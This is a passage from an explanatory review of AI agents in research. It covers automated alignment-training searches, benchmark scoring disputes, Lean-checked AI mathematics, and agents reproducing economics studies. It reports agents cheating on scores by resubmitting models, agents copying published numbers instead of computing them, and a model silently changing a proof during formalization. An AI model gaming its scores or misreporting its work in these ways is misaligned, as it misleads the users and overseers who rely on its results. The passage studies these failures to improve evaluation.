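On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another, and a model scores the worst moment from 1 to 10. The selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

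Using several benchmarks seems essential. When a team of agents worked on only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the distance there. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Agents that worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also did well on it, but almost none of the gain carried over to the others. Some of their methods simply taught the model to refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

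Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a better method. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on four methods from different places in the ranking. For hidden instructions, the audit score fell from 8.7 for the untrained model to 2.5 for a method in the middle of the ranking and 2.1 for the winner (lower is safer). For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. They treat this as an open question because they tested so few methods, but the results are roughly what one would expect if moving from the middle of the ranking to the top mostly improves the benchmark score rather than the method.

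A method could also pass while doing some damage to the model's general abilities, which the researchers measured with three short tests. Only clear damage ruled a method out. The instruction-following test has 200 prompts, so its margin of error is wide, and a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. The winning methods lowered this score on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

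For the human comparison, the team recruited 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, all of whom had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea to write a proposal for a training method. Together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, which the team implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

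Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. First, the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, whereas the agents revised theirs for hours. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method share a core mechanism and differ mainly in refinements, so much of the agents' advantage there may have come from iteration. Second, the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. The best human idea was the best of about four, since 30 ideas were spread over seven failures, so the same effect would raise its score by about 1 standard error. Chen and colleagues also note that people at leading AI companies, with more time and better incentives, might have produced stronger ideas.

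Agents are still a cheap way to find promising methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, excluding processors, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Their claims are also worded more carefully in the paper than in the earlier blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The blog version says that an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works. The paper calls the benchmarks "pre-specified" instead, and its title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

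The monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three for its failure, but none of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it may have overlooked some tricks for the same reasons the agents treated them as acceptable.

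### When the scoring rule is in doubt

Designers of research tasks have to decide what counts as success, and reasonable decisions can lead to very different results. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

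A model's score can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% (50 of 70) if the tester throws out the 30 tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure shows what a user would get from the model as it behaves now, but may understate what it could do if it tried honestly. A tester who throws the tasks out assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

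The answer key may be wrong as well. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and addressed errors in 42% of them. Experts wrote these problems, and they have definite answers, so benchmarks in less exact fields may well contain errors too. If 10 of 100 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 90. A model that scores 97 has probably seen the key or learned to make the same mistakes. Such errors matter little while every model scores 5%, but they can decide the ranking once several models score near the top.

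Checking an answer key is slow, so designers usually check only a sample. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark before using it. That would catch a badly broken benchmark but could easily miss a low error rate. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong labels about 28% of the time.

Even when the score on each task is correct, someone has to decide how to combine the scores. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested whether four agents could improve on published methods for 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, 10.4%, but more than half of that came from gains of 64.4% and 46.4% on two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 9.6% and was the best agent on nine benchmarks, compared with six for Opus. Which is the better researcher depends on whether one prefers rare large gains or frequent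 smaller ones.

### What the designers had already decided

A good score on a sound task shows that the agent made progress on the stated metric. This is useful because a separate program measured the result, so nobody had to trust the agent's own report. If the method also works on data that wasn't used to choose it, there is reason to believe the improvement isn't just luck.

Chen and colleagues had done much of the research before the agents started. They had decided which failures mattered, found benchmarks for them, and kept only models with enough room to improve. Within those limits, the 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 that started without one. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, giving each agent a different vague direction helped a lot. People had chosen the question in both studies, so neither comparison tests whether an agent could have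 chosen it.

The score also has to be interpreted. Only the comparison with worked examples showed how much of the gain on PostTrainBench might be due to format, and only the test on other benchmarks showed that a 70.9% improvement was specific to one of them. An agent optimizing only for a higher score has no reason to run such tests unless the designers have made them part of the score.

The evidence on whether agents abandon failed approaches is mixed. On PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good answers, and most kept adjusting the data and settings instead of trying a different kind of training. Chen and colleagues found that agents working on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty did switch to another kind of training when it scored better. Wen and colleagues found that agents without a fixed workflow used few resources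 to test an idea before committing to it. So agents can drop a method when another scores better. They may do worse without a score. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents an open-ended question, had experts grade the results, and found the agents poor at backtracking. Chen and colleagues also note, as a limit of their own work, that some alignment failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve.

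## Mathematical results checked by proof software

Mathematics comes closer than other research to having a fixed scoring rule, because a correct proof settles its theorem for good and software can check every step. Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI companies and their employees announced hundreds of new mathematical results. Most of the disputes that followed were about things the software does not check.

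### How Lean checks a proof

Formalization means rewriting a theorem and its proof in a language that a computer can check step by step. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Lean, a programming language in which a statement is roughly a specification of what would count as evidence for it, and a proof is an object that meets that specification. For example, evidence that a is even consists of a number k and a proof that a = k + k. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is then a small program that takes such a k for a and a similar number m for b, and returns k + m as the evidence for a + b. Lean checks that a + b equals (k + m) + (k + m), using rules of arithmetic that it has already checked. Lean would reject a program that returned only k.

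People and models rarely write these proof objects out in full. They usually build them with commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks the result. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a proof fail, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept an invalid proof.

A checked proof can still be wrong or incomplete. The kernel could have a bug, so careful checkers also run important proofs through a second, independently written one. Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, but an author can declare more, and someone who declared the Riemann hypothesis an axiom could then "prove" it in one line. A proof may also have gaps, because Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing argument while they work on the rest, and it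 accepts the file with a warning. A single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on "sorry".

All of this is quick to check. It is harder to tell whether the formal statement matches the theorem that people care about, and no kernel can decide that. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, stresses that acceptance by the kernel shows only that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms and definitions, not that the statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new.

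### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, as with 11 and 13. One way to put this is that for every number N, some p larger than N is prime and has p + 2 prime as well. In Lean:

`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

Suppose the translator writes "if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime" instead of "p is prime and p + 2 is prime":

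`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, p.Prime → (p + 2).Prime`

In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So it is enough to choose p = 2N + 4, which is larger than N and is not prime, because it is even and greater than 2. Lean will accept this proof because it is valid, but it proves nothing about twin primes. The two versions differ by one symbol. A real research problem may depend on dozens of definitions in other files, and any of them could contain a similar mistake.

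Such errors are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections of wrong formalizations by October 2026 (some statements may have needed more than one). For the Annals dataset, researchers formalized 50 theorems by hand, reviewed them, and then used two language models to look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the 50. For another seven, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers fixed the errors, and nobody has found another since the release.

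A formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem is often false, and the failure to prove it may reveal the mistake. Incorrect statements that are too easy to prove are more dangerous, especially when an AI system is searching for any proof that Lean will accept. People can guard against this by writing and reviewing the statement before the system starts. On the Lean project's public leaderboard, for example, the organizers review the problems, and a tool called comparator verifies the submitted solutions.

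### Old solutions to "open" problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database the problems came from, objected that "open" in the database means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Weil deleted the post.

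Lean would not have prevented this, because it accepts a correct proof whether or not the theorem is new. To check whether the result was new, Bloom had to compare the claim with the literature. The episode also showed that the model was useful for searching the literature. The mathematician Terence Tao considered this the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, since different papers often describe the same problem in different terms.

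### First Proof

First Proof, a project that 11 mathematicians started in February 2026, asks questions whose answers its organizers have found but not yet published, to avoid the reuse of old solutions. *First Proof* (2026) presents ten such questions that came up in the organizers' own research. The organizers posted encrypted answers, gave everyone about a week to try the problems, and then released the solutions. They set no formal grading scheme and considered ten questions too few for a benchmark. The questions cover only the last stage of mathematical research, after somebody has chosen the problem and the framework.

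Publicly available models claimed to have proved all ten First Proof problems, but only two of the proofs held up when experts read them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI did better with an unreleased model, and in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) it judged at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct. The company, which has mathematicians on its staff, had initially thought its ordinary-prose proof for problem 2 was correct too, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analyses.

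OpenAI's staff had also helped the model. They sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The rules of First Proof excluded human mathematical input. This help doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it makes it much less clear what the model could do alone. Picking the right proof from several is difficult mathematical work, and a model that produces one correct proof and three wrong ones has not solved the problem if it cannot tell which one is correct.

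The organizers ran a second batch as a formal benchmark between March and June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built around publicly available models. Anonymous specialists graded the answers to ten new problems. Scientific American reported that the best result was six or seven problems basically right. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, told an audience that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check. The graders were reading proofs written in prose, where a phrase like "it follows that" can hide a missing argument.

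For the third batch, the organizers ran five systems and allowed each system one attempt and 24 hours. Two or three referees scored each submission from −1 to 1, and the organizers counted 0.5 or more as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) relays the results, which came out in October. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. The top three had web search on. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and received a zero for each, so it solved three of the five it attempted. A mathematician might prefer a system that declines some problems to one that answers everything and leaves the reader to find the errors.

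### One counterexample, then ten results

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives nearly 2n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does very much better: for every c > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+c) once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians then verified the result in a companion paper. Mentat's *The redemption proof* points out that one of them was Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI's claims about his database seven months earlier.

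The proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to one deep theorem that the proof relied on and that nobody had yet formalized. The work needed to formalize a proof therefore depends heavily on what is already in Lean's library, and it is often much less. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalized 20 papers on optimization in about 111,000 lines, though people had to correct its output by hand.

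On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on topics including sphere packing, error-correcting codes and a problem related to cryptography. A version of Astra, then unreleased, found the arguments. People used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost of each result, and noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

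SiliconANGLE (2026) observed that outside mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered. Bloom called the results "big news" and rated them above the unit-distance counterexample. But experts who went through the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. The Lean files could not show whether the ideas came from those papers, because a formal proof records the theorems it uses but not the source of the idea to combine them.

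### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had proved that such a flow need not stay smooth and can develop a singularity in finite time. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, and formalization and checking took another 17 hours. OpenAI told reporters about the result before it published the proof.

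The announcement led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticizing the company for announcing the result without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

OpenAI's manuscript is 166 pages long and comes with a Lean proof, but this does not mean that Lean has checked the manuscript itself. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, whereas the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used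 the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which is correct, but the proof the user started with is still wrong.

Something similar happened in the Navier–Stokes files, although in this case the researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. One lemma in the manuscript controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean files needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. The manuscript and the Lean files also bound a term involving pressure by different quantities, using different arguments.

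Lean checked a complete proof of the main theorem, so if the theorem's formal statement is right, these differences do not threaten it. But they matter to anyone who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives or learn the method from the manuscript, which still needs ordinary review. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim is about all possible texts, though, so we can probably learn little from it about how hard it is to compare one carefully written paper with its Lean version.

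In November, AFP reported that mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof looked correct but had not yet fully examined it (*Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" solved.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI then gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. A family may cover more than one problem, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*), so dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

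Roughly 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to the repository's figure cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 families had no Lean version of theirs. Existing Lean files may cover only part of the work. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside survey of the release, lists a family of nine manuscripts of which four had Lean files, and these covered only technical lemmas. The survey records which files OpenAI supplied, but its reviewers did not compile them.

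Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

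Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (29 November 2026) still gives the figures of three withdrawals and about 42% formalized. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only errors someone has found, so it is not an error rate. Few people can have read more than a small part of the release, and nobody seems to have published a count of results that outside mathematicians have confirmed. Sutherland expects most to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The article also reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. This is a small sample from one field, but it suggests that even if every proof were checked, most of the work of picking out the relevant results would remain.

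OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. It did not publish the prompts, the model's name or the computing time for each problem, though it said the average was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports Sutherland's view that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. Readers can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but to judge what a model can do on its own, they need to know the prompts, the number of attempts and the failures. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the questions itself, which were very specialized or went against what experts believed.

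The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had published recommendations a week earlier, asking companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing time, and to supply formal proofs where possible. OpenAI consulted the group about the release but followed its advice only in part. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group said that taking part did not mean it had validated the results, and called the release a first step. Engadget, however, described the group as having confirmed the results.

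Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This seems right, and the main drawback for the company would have been a smaller headline number. OpenAI's next announcement, on 27 October, presented three formalized results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast a computer can solve certain logic problems. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that Lean confirmed them.

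### Correctness and understanding

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. The next day the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's wording, and separate proof checkers then validated the proof. Sutherland also checked it on his own computer.

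This is about as strong as formal verification can get, and it took a day. But James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge said he had not mastered the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, criticized him for releasing a proof he did not fully understand, as *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports.

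Mathematicians had made similar complaints about the October manuscripts. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

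The practical argument behind these complaints is that people value the proof of a hard problem partly because its methods may solve other problems, and they cannot reuse a method they cannot find in the text. *Studying proof data with proof theory* adds that opaque proofs leave later researchers to work out what an argument depends on, what it establishes, and which parts are there only because of how a machine produced it.

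In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a mathematician normally reads a proof line by line and comes away both convinced and with a deep understanding of why the theorem is true. For the Riemann hypothesis, he was ready to trust the computer first and work to understand the proof afterwards. A correct proof is useful even if nobody understands it, because mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the hypothesis was true, and a proof turns all of these into theorems.

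Mathematicians have sometimes understood an AI-generated proof soon after it appeared. As of 1 August, OpenAI listed five papers by other researchers that built on the unit-distance counterexample, including one that disproved another well-known conjecture for real numbers. These papers are also good evidence that the result mattered. But its proof was 18 pages long, the problem was famous, and nine mathematicians had written a companion paper. Few of the 722 manuscripts will get as much attention.

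The case for putting correctness first is therefore strong for a theorem that many others depend on, but much weaker for an obscure problem. If nobody needs the theorem, most of its value lies in the ideas behind the proof, which people cannot learn from a proof they cannot follow. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand its results, and models could also write explanations. As with the Navier–Stokes manuscript, Lean would have checked the formal proof but not these explanations. An error in an explanation is less serious than one in the theorem, because a reader who can follow the explanation may notice it.

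## Reproduction and replication by independent agents

A Lean file contains everything a computer needs to check its theorem, but no such file exists for an experiment, so the closest substitute is for somebody else to repeat the study. This is expensive when people do it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study from one of ten leading economics journals. AI agents can now do much of this work, though researchers have tested them mostly on papers written by people, and mostly in the social sciences.

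### How an agent reproduces a study

An agent can reproduce a study by running the authors' code or by writing new code from the paper's description of the method. Replication requires new data, which somebody first has to find or collect.

Writing new code takes the most steps. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (April 2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues built a system that keeps these steps separate. First, a language model reads the paper being reproduced and describes its method without any of the results. The description covers the data sources, which observations its authors dropped, how they constructed each variable and the formula behind each table. Another model copies the numbers from the tables, and the system makes a version of each table with labels but empty cells. The system also selects the data files, in the least processed form available.

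The agent receives only the method, the blank tables and the data. It explores the data, writes and runs a program for each table, fixes any errors and fills in the table. It may not open the paper or the original code, or search for them online. In an early version, agents could see the published results and often copied them. The researchers therefore check which files and web addresses each agent opened, and look for answers typed directly into its code.

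The system then compares the new numbers with the published ones, which requires a tolerance. Suppose a study reports that a training course raised hourly wages by $1.80, with a standard error of $0.80, and the agent gets $0.30. The sign is right, and the difference of $1.50 is 1.9 standard errors, so the agent's number falls within the study's 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Kohler and colleagues also give letter grades: A for a number within 2% of the original, B up to 20%, C up to 40%, D up to 60%, E for anything further off or with the wrong sign, and F for a missing number. The agent's $0.30 would get an E because it is only a sixth of the published effect.

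A tolerance based on standard errors makes sense for new data, because a new sample gives a somewhat different estimate by chance. Reanalyzing the same data involves no such variation, so a correct reproduction should match almost to the last digit unless the analysis uses random numbers. Agreement within 1.96 standard errors is therefore a lenient test of a reproduction.

Finally, the agent or another model has to find the cause of any mismatch, because the mismatch alone does not show who made the mistake. In the system of Kohler and colleagues, a model compares the agent's code with the original code and traces each difference to a cause. The data may be incomplete, the paper's description may not match the original code, an earlier model may have summarized the method badly, or the agent may have ignored its instructions.

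An agent that has the original code can skip most of this. It installs the right software, corrects file paths, runs the scripts and compares the output with the paper.

### Running the authors' code

Brodeur and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on this easier task. At seven events between February and November 2024, they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team one of 12 published studies, with its data and code. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the "AI-led" teams, people operated ChatGPT but were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves, and they could run only the analysis code ChatGPT gave them. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks.

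| | Without AI | With ChatGPT | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Average time to reproduction | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams with at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

A major error is one that could, in theory, affect the claims under test. Teams that used ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. This difference is statistically significant, unlike the differences in minor errors. It is unclear why they found fewer. People may have relied on ChatGPT too much, but the teams that used it most found somewhat more errors than those that used it least. The sample is too small to tell whether that was due to chance.

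Teams missed an average of 85% of the errors that the organizers already knew were in the studies they handed out. The miss rate was about 15 percentage points higher for AI-led teams than for teams without AI, which would put the latter at roughly 78%. Nearly all of these teams reproduced the results, so a team can reproduce a study without noticing what is wrong with it.

The 37% figure is also out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window, and Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do. They had already reproduced all the selected results themselves with only small changes, such as new file paths, so the failures came from how the teams worked, not from the studies.

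Coding agents, which run and repair programs without a person relaying messages, do much better. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two of them the data and code of 54 papers, with 221 tasks such as finding a particular coefficient. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Much of the gap arose because Codex often gave up when a software package was missing or a file path existed only on the original author's computer, whereas Claude Code always found a way to run the code.

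These figures are not directly comparable with the 37%. Except in ten tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, so their rates are probably higher than an agent would achieve on a random selection of papers. But people had also reproduced the results used in the 2024 experiment beforehand, so most of the improvement is probably real.

The ten exceptions could not be completed because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to report this. Both agents recognized all ten when they saw only the code and data. When the researchers added the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks dropped to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents took the expected numbers from the paper. The researchers then asked the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to those in the paper. Claude Code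 scored 70.0% and Codex 60.0%.

Alizadeh and colleagues compare Claude Code's 70.0% with its original 100% and attribute the drop to the wording of the leading instruction. But the agents also had the paper in this test, so the fairer comparison is with the 63.3% that Claude Code scored with the paper alone. Over ten tasks with three runs each, it got 19 of 30 attempts right with the paper alone and 21 with the leading instruction added. The instruction visibly lowered only Codex's score, while access to the paper's results was enough to lower Claude Code's. An editor who wants to know whether a study can be reproduced should therefore keep its results away from the agent.

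Older benchmarks show how recent this ability is. CORE-Bench, from 2024, uses the code and data of 90 papers in computer science, biology and the social sciences. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the best agent at its launch scored 19% on the hardest level. In December 2025, after correcting some grading errors by hand, the team behind the benchmark's leaderboard declared it solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists a score of 77.8% with Opus 4.5 and a run cost of $87. By June 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues were using CORE-Bench in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* as a case study of what to do with a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between strong agents.

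Calling CORE-Bench "solved" may be a slight overstatement. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex on its 28 social-science papers, and both agents got everything right. When the researchers removed titles, author names and other identifying details, Claude Code reproduced 81.0% of the papers and Codex 69.0%. With the details included, the agents may have recognized some papers and recalled or inferred the answers. On the researchers' own benchmark, which omits such details, agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended as on older ones, so memory probably does not explain those results.

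### Rewriting the code from the text

Rerunning a paper's original code repeats any mistakes in that code. A new program written from the paper alone can expose them, but it also tests whether the paper describes the method well enough for anyone else to use it.

Kohler and colleagues tried this on 48 economics and political science papers that human teams had already verified as reproducible. They tested seven combinations of a model and an agent program. The best, GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced, and more than 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the original. The worst used the same model in a different program and got 75% of the signs right, so the software around the model matters a great deal here too.

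The 91% overstates how well the agent did. Guessing "positive" every time would get 68% of the signs right. The figure also leaves out coefficients the agent failed to produce. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 produced 86% of the coefficients, so it got the sign right for about 78% of the total. The best agents earned an average grade of A on about a quarter of whole tables and an A or B on about 60%. That is impressive for a program that has never seen the original code, but few editors would accept a reproduction in which 40% of the tables differed more than slightly from the originals.

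The largest source of error was the papers, whose descriptions often lacked detail or did not match the code. In one study, the data recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper did not say which number stood for the Democrats. One agent guessed 100, and another correctly guessed 200. Another paper reported a statistic without saying which of several versions it had used. A language model assigned these causes, and when people audited a sample of 49, they confirmed only 33 and were unsure about ten of the others. Descriptions that lack detail are a common problem, but the exact share of errors they cause is uncertain.

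*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) argues that agents struggle to repeat published work because authors write only enough detail to satisfy reviewers, which is less than an agent needs, and leave out failed experiments to make a tidier story. The paper proposes replacing the usual article with a package containing the reasoning, the full code, a record of abandoned attempts and the raw output behind each claim. Producing this package should be easier for a research agent than for a person, because the agent's plans, code and logs already exist as files.

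A mismatch with the original result does not always mean there is an error. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had a language model reanalyse 180 studies from their original data. The model obtained a usable estimate for 169 of them and reached the original conclusion in 80% of these. The effect size matched in only 24%, using a tolerance of 0.05 in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Among the studies that human researchers had also reanalysed, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans in 83%, while the effect size matched in 40% and 28%. Competent analysts often make different reasonable choices with the same data, so requiring an exact match is fair when someone reruns the code but harsh when someone rewrites the analysis.

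In machine learning, the best-known test of this kind is PaperBench, which breaks 20 papers from a 2024 conference into 8,316 small requirements that a language model grades. The best agent in the original study scored 27%, compared with 41% for human experts under similar conditions. Those agents ran models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which developers have since replaced several times, so the 27% is now mainly of historical interest. ReplicationBench, another early benchmark, also made agents write, run and debug the code without human help. More recently, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had a Codex agent work through twelve case studies in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. They published the prompts and the agent's complete working folders, so other researchers can check how it reached each number.

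### Testing a claim on new data

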